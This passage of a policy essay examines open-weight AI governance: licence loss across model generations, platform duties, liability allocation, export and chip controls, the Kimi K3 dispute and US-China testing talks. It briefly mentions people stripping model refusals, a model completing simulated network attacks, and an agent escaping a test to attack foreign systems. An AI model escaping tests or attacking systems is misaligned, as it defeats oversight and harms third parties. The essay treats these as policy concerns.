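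Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public records what terms applied to a model. After one generation, this was possible 38 per cent of the time. The figure rose above half at some points between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because from there on more than 80 per cent of models lack enough public evidence to determine their terms.

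Missing paperwork explains most of the loss, but some modifiers replace strict terms with looser ones. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) describes a model built on Llama 3 that was relabelled with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and found at least one licensing problem in 55.46 per cent of the models it analysed. Relabelling is a little more likely when a merger combines restricted and unrestricted models. In Xu and colleagues' data, 6.6 per cent of these merged models ended up with permissive terms, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parents were restricted. Licence terms are lost even more often when someone builds a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences written specifically for AI survived that step only 4.2 per cent of the time.

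Ordinary software does better. Xu and colleagues scored how strict the licences on Python packages were, starting from packages with the strictest terms. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They attribute this to packages listing the other packages they need in a machine-readable form. The comparison is loose because the score measures how strict a licence is, not whether an ethical restriction remains, but it suggests that open publication need not destroy the record.

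These findings concern notices, and a legal obligation may remain after its notice is lost. They also come from one platform at one time. Even so, someone making the fifth successive modification to a model can hardly follow terms that nobody passed on to them.

Licence restrictions may also achieve little even when users can see them. Srikumar and colleagues point out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will seldom know whom to sue. The Japanese project LLM-jp gave up on restrictions altogether. Its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend misuse may ignore the licence, while responsible users bear the burden of complying with it. That is a good reason not to rely on a licence to stop criminals. Restrictions may still influence a company that has a reputation to protect and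 a legal department, if the company can find out which restrictions apply.

### What hosting platforms should do

Hosting platforms are well placed to repair licensing records, since most modified models pass through them. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules, two of which filled in a model's missing licence terms from its ancestors. Those two had no effect on the seven-generation horizon when platforms enforced them for fewer than half of the models with missing terms, and they worked reliably only when enforcement was nearly complete. Many models have no ancestor with clear terms to copy.

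The third rule required every model to declare its terms, and applied restrictions by default where no ancestor had clear ones. On average it moved the horizon to 7.3 generations with 25 per cent enforcement, 8.5 with 50 per cent and 19.8 with 75 per cent. Part of this gain is artificial, because a model whose maker never intended any restriction would still get one, so the record would be complete but not always correct. A platform could require a declaration and label unclear cases "unknown", which would be more honest, but those cases would be just as hard to judge.

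Platforms could help without settling such questions. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically show the terms of a model's ancestors beside its own and warn users when they conflict. Platforms could use the same ancestry records to pass on safety warnings. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at 16,977 models that scanners or researchers had flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 had known fine-tuned descendants, but those descendants totaled 419, including 32 of the medical model MedAlpaca. A platform could notify the makers of all 419 with little effort. The count leaves out descendants whose makers never declared which models they built on, which is another reason to require that declaration.

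Deciding which models to allow is more difficult. Srikumar and colleagues describe two approaches. A platform can review models after complaints and remove those that break the law or its own rules, or it can check a model's documentation before hosting it. Checking first could catch a dangerous model before anyone copies it, but it works poorly for developers who publish frequent small updates, and it might make the platform legally a publisher. Hugging Face also has more than two million repositories and could not examine them all closely.

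A limited duty for platforms seems workable. They would respond to complaints about most models, and would check in advance only new frontier models and modified versions of models known to be dangerous. Platforms would check whether the required tests had been done, and a regulator would judge the results. Platforms can do little more than that, because people who have kept a banned model's files can post them elsewhere.

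The EU places provider duties on the developer, not the platform, and its Code of Practice encourages clear documentation before release. That documentation helps later users only if the platform keeps it attached to models derived from the original.

### The cheapest precaution

Courts also assign duties after the fact, when they decide who pays for a harm. Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applied the idea to AI in comments on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. ICLE wants a developer's duty of care to depend on what it could foresee and how much control it has over its users, with courts working out the details case by case.

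In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer publishes a general model. A small firm fine-tunes it to suggest drug doses, a platform hosts the new version, a service company runs it, and a clinic uses it. The fine-tuned version is less likely than the original to include questions about kidney disease, so some patients get too much of a drug. Without precautions, the expected harm at this clinic is €1 million a year.

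| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm tests its version on dosing cases | €40,000 | 70% |
| A pharmacist at the clinic checks the doses | €150,000 | 80% |
| The developer tests the effects of medical fine-tuning and publishes warnings | €1 million | 30% |

The firm's tests are the best value, preventing €700,000 of harm for €40,000. If the pharmacist then catches 80 per cent of the remaining €300,000, the clinic prevents another €240,000 for €150,000, which is still worth doing. The platform and the service company can do little about a wrong dose, though the platform could display the firm's test results and the service company could keep the records investigators would need.

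Those two precautions leave €60,000 of harm. The developer's tests would prevent 30 per cent of it, or €18,000, at a cost of €1 million, so they would not be worth running for this clinic alone. But if the model is used in 100 similar supply chains, the same tests prevent €1.8 million of harm and are worth their cost.

So looking for a single cheapest avoider can mislead. Here the firm and the clinic should both take precautions, and the developer should too if enough people build on its model. A court looking at one patient's injury would probably miss this, because it would see the full cost of the developer's precautions but only a small part of their benefit. Regulation is better suited to precautions that protect many supply chains at once, such as testing a popular model before release.

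Liability also works only against someone who can pay. If the "firm" is an anonymous hobbyist, a lawsuit would do little for the patient, and the threat of one will not make the hobbyist more careful. But the clinic can still choose where its model comes from, and holding it responsible for that choice would encourage clinics to buy from firms that test their models and carry insurance.

The case for placing duties on the cheapest avoider, the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, fails for deliberate misuse. A person who modifies a model to help build a weapon could prevent the harm at no cost by not doing it, but a lawsuit will not deter him and he could never pay for the damage. Srikumar and colleagues similarly distinguish reckless use, which product-safety rules can reduce, from intentional misuse, which may need public-safety measures such as better security at biological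 laboratories. Among the actors in the supply chain, the developer has the best chance to prevent harm from intentional misuse, but only before publishing the model.

### Should developers pay for other people's changes?

The main argument for holding developers liable for modified versions of their models is that the developer alone decides to publish and cannot reverse that decision. Developers can also predict some modifications, since they know that people will remove a capable model's refusals within days of its release. A developer that expected to pay for the resulting harm would have a reason to filter its training data or withhold a dangerous model. Without liability, the developer keeps the reputation and business that a popular model brings, while other people bear much of the risk.

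*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* supports a limited form of this liability, although it opposes restricting access to open weights. It would hold commercial distributors proportionately responsible for foreseeable harms, following the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It generally exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. In the invented chain, the firm that made the dosing model would probably be the manufacturer of its version, though courts have yet to decide what counts as a substantial change to a model.

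American law may be moving in the same direction. A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

One argument against holding developers liable for modified versions of their models is that a developer cannot see who modifies a published model, refuse them or charge them according to the risk. It may also earn nothing from a free release, and so have no income to insure thousands of versions made by strangers. ICLE warns that presuming developers liable for every foundation model could amount to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. It adds that an undue burden on developers could stifle innovation. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* reports that a 2023 policy brief singled out liability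 for downstream harm as especially troublesome for open developers. Misplaced liability can also reduce safety, because if the developer always pays, the firm in the example has less reason to spend €40,000 on tests.

These objections are persuasive against holding a developer liable for everything others build from its model, but much weaker against holding it liable for carelessness before release. A developer cannot control the people who modify its model, but it can test how the model behaves with the refusals removed. If that test would have shown that the model gives serious help with a weapon, and the developer did not run it or released the model anyway, it is reasonable to hold the developer liable for some of the harm. A modifier who supplied the dangerous knowledge should be liable for the harm that knowledge caused.

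Investigators could often separate these cases by removing the original model's refusals and giving it the same task. If it performs as well as the modified version, the ability was there when the developer published the weights. The test works less well when the original model was nearly capable and a modifier supplied the rest. This could happen with Evo 2, the DNA model, if someone extended the fine-tuning that partly restored its knowledge of human viruses. Its developers had deliberately excluded those viruses from the training data, so a court might well clear them under a reasonable-care standard. Under strict liability they would pay anyway, and later developers would have less reason to take the same precaution.

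## Rules that stop at a national border

A court can make an American developer pay if it finds the developer liable for a careless release, but collecting the same judgment from a Beijing company with no American assets would be very hard. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, and Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Critics of a common domestic framework therefore object that it would restrain local developers while everyone, including criminals, could still download foreign weights.

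Some national rules do apply abroad. Under the EU's AI Act, a Chinese company that sells access to its model in Europe risks a fine, though a company that only posts its model's weights online has less to lose.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The objection became practical in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes the model as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. In government tests, Kimi K3 sometimes completed a simulated attack on a company network, though less reliably than the best closed models.

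American businesses already used Chinese models because they were cheap. According to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Airbnb's customer service agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Composer 2 model in the coding tool Cursor was built on a version of Kimi. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

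Officials had looked for ways to discourage such use since 2025, and K3 revived the effort. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* and *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describe several options:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organisations;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
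- limiting government purchases;
- issuing an official warning against using the models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that had copied American models.

The signatories of the July letter and Amodei both warned against a crackdown, although they disagreed about much else. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies. Beijing promised to retaliate against any penalties. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said restrictions would not halt China's progress.

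Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the administration was still considering a ban in late August. By early December it had not imposed one. Reuters reported on 20 November that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. The officials were discussing a milder rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they used, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. On the same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report whose recommendations included building an American alternative, tracking which models businesses run and penalising illicit copying.

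The Entity List might have achieved little anyway. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on it, yet Hugging Face ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines during the July break-in.

### Why a ban on business use would miss attackers

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei objected that people who want to carry out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A recent case supports him. The House committees describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models Airbnb may use would not have affected that attacker.

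Uko (2026) says in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could also make a ban almost unenforceable. Someone could rename a downloaded model to hide its origin. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that people outside the United States would still have access.

The House committees also worry that a Chinese model might contain hidden flaws, or that American companies might come to depend on it and then face higher prices. Honest businesses bear those risks, and a ban or a disclosure rule could reduce them.

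### What export law can reach

Export controls on open-weight models work "only at the right chokepoints", Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September 2026).

American export law places few limits on AI models once they are published. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7*, the export rules do not apply, with some exceptions, to unclassified software or technology that the public can obtain and freely pass on. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category for model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it covered only advanced closed models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally removed the category in November 2026.

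The government can do more before publication, as it showed with Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving access to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Khawam adds that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. The government later eased the restriction.

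It is unclear whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model on an American server. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights never leave the country. Posting the weights online would more clearly be an export, because anyone abroad could copy them. An order issued before publication could probably stop an American developer from posting them, but Moonshot needs no American licence to upload its own model in China.

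| Stage | American developer | Chinese developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Export law rarely applies | Controls on chips and rented computing |
| Trained but unpublished | A licence order could probably stop publication | Almost no control |
| Hosted for foreign users | Legally disputed | Almost no control |
| Published | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

### Chips and rented computing

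American law can therefore affect a Chinese developer mainly through computing power. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Neither company responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

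In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, said in guidance that advanced chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad needed a licence. But Chinese companies could also rent time on other companies' chips. A rule in force since 19 November covers this. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

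"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take

10²⁵ / (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or a little over a year. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power, without triggering the rule, to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but too slowly to keep up with the frontier.

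Smuggling and better development methods both weaken export controls on chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. The controls did not stop DeepSeek, but its success does not show how fast it would have progressed with more chips.

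Chip controls may also give Chinese developers a reason to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that a company short of chips struggles to serve users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can supply the computing power for users. The controls could therefore delay a dangerous Chinese model but make its developer more likely to release the weights. Amodei supports chip controls mainly to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, and expects them to help only indirectly against misuse.

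### Copying through distillation

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build K3, and of switching access methods to avoid detection. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

Developers of closed models can act without waiting for a law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to distillation attempts in October by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. But copying can look much like ordinary use. The House committees say Chinese developers hid behind proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so closing one account may accomplish little.

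Success would delay Chinese models without making them safer. The delay would still have some value. If it gave defenders three more months to repair software, an attacker who later downloaded a capable model would find fewer targets. But the delay would be hard to sustain, because once a strong open-weight model exists, other developers can distil from it and nobody can cut them off.

### Conditions on hosts and cloud companies

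Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. A rule requiring such providers to monitor their services could cover models from any country. That monitoring would cover an attacker who rents K3 from an American company, but not one who uses a foreign service or runs a smaller model at home.

The proposal to make hosts liable for any breach would go much further. A host cannot guarantee the security of a model it did not train, so a cautious company might drop Chinese models altogether. That would effectively ban most business use, and it would be as weak against criminals as an outright ban. It would be fairer to hold hosts liable for failing to monitor their own services, because they can control that.

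Hosting platforms could also delay the spread of a foreign model that had failed a required test. But Chinese platforms such as ModelScope could still distribute it unless China adopted a similar rule.

### What China asks of its own developers

Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Since it has not done so, he concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July President Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster sees an unresolved tension between these aims, not a decision to support open weights regardless of the risk.

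China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, dated September 2026, is guidance, so it does not by itself bind open-weight developers or require them to pass a test before publication. China's binding rules are most developed for services hosted inside the country, where Webster says they focus on political censorship and monitoring. They do little about what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

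He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to crack down, because it already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. China could also restrict its models for commercial reasons. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a limit would weaken the objection that foreign weights would remain available despite American rules, even if China's reasons had nothing to do with safety.

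### Tests that both countries could accept

Amodei says that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because they threaten China too. Hedlin thinks agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because each would give up something comparable. If an American proposal burdened only Chinese developers, China could dismiss it as an attempt to cripple its industry. He also compares sharing safeguards to how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

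The presidents met in Washington in September, and Axios reported that the United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

These talks make modest cooperation possible. Officials could warn each other when an agent escapes a test and attacks foreign systems, or agree on how to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons. Tests of a model's hacking ability would be harder to share, since they can reveal weaknesses that each country wants to exploit or repair first. The United States would also have to share tests that the June executive order lets its officials classify.

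A shared limit on publishing weights is much further off. American negotiators would be asking China to hold back models while the US review framework is voluntary and reportedly excludes open models. A first step might be for both countries to require the same biology test before publication and exchange the results. Each government would still decide whether its own developers could publish a model, but it would have the test results first.

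### What a national rule can still achieve

Without an agreement, strict American rules could shift the open-weight market towards China. Just Security argues that governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because most cannot afford to train their own, so shutting down American models would send these users to Chinese ones. Lawfare notes that Z.AI published GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic. This shows how quickly an alternative can appear, but Z.AI could not have developed the model in response to the order in one day.

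Supporters of national rules can reply that the newest abilities still appear first in American closed models. Hedlin cites estimates that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and produced 59 significant models last year, compared with China's 35. As long as open models trail by months, American rules can reveal a dangerous ability before foreign weights make it widely available. They can also stop an American developer from publishing a frontier model's weights, which would end that delay at once.

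The reply is weaker for American open-weight models behind the frontier. By Raschka's December estimates, Amazon's Ergo was about 84 days behind the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American rule that blocked Ergo because of its general ability would have denied Amazon's users an American alternative while withholding little from attackers, who could already download the stronger Chinese model.

A legislature could exempt a model from its rules when the weights of a foreign model with the same dangerous abilities are already public. This would spare local developers pointless restrictions, but regulators would have to compare the specific abilities, since a model that is weaker overall may still be more capable in biology. They would also have to prevent small increases in ability over the foreign model from adding up to a large one.
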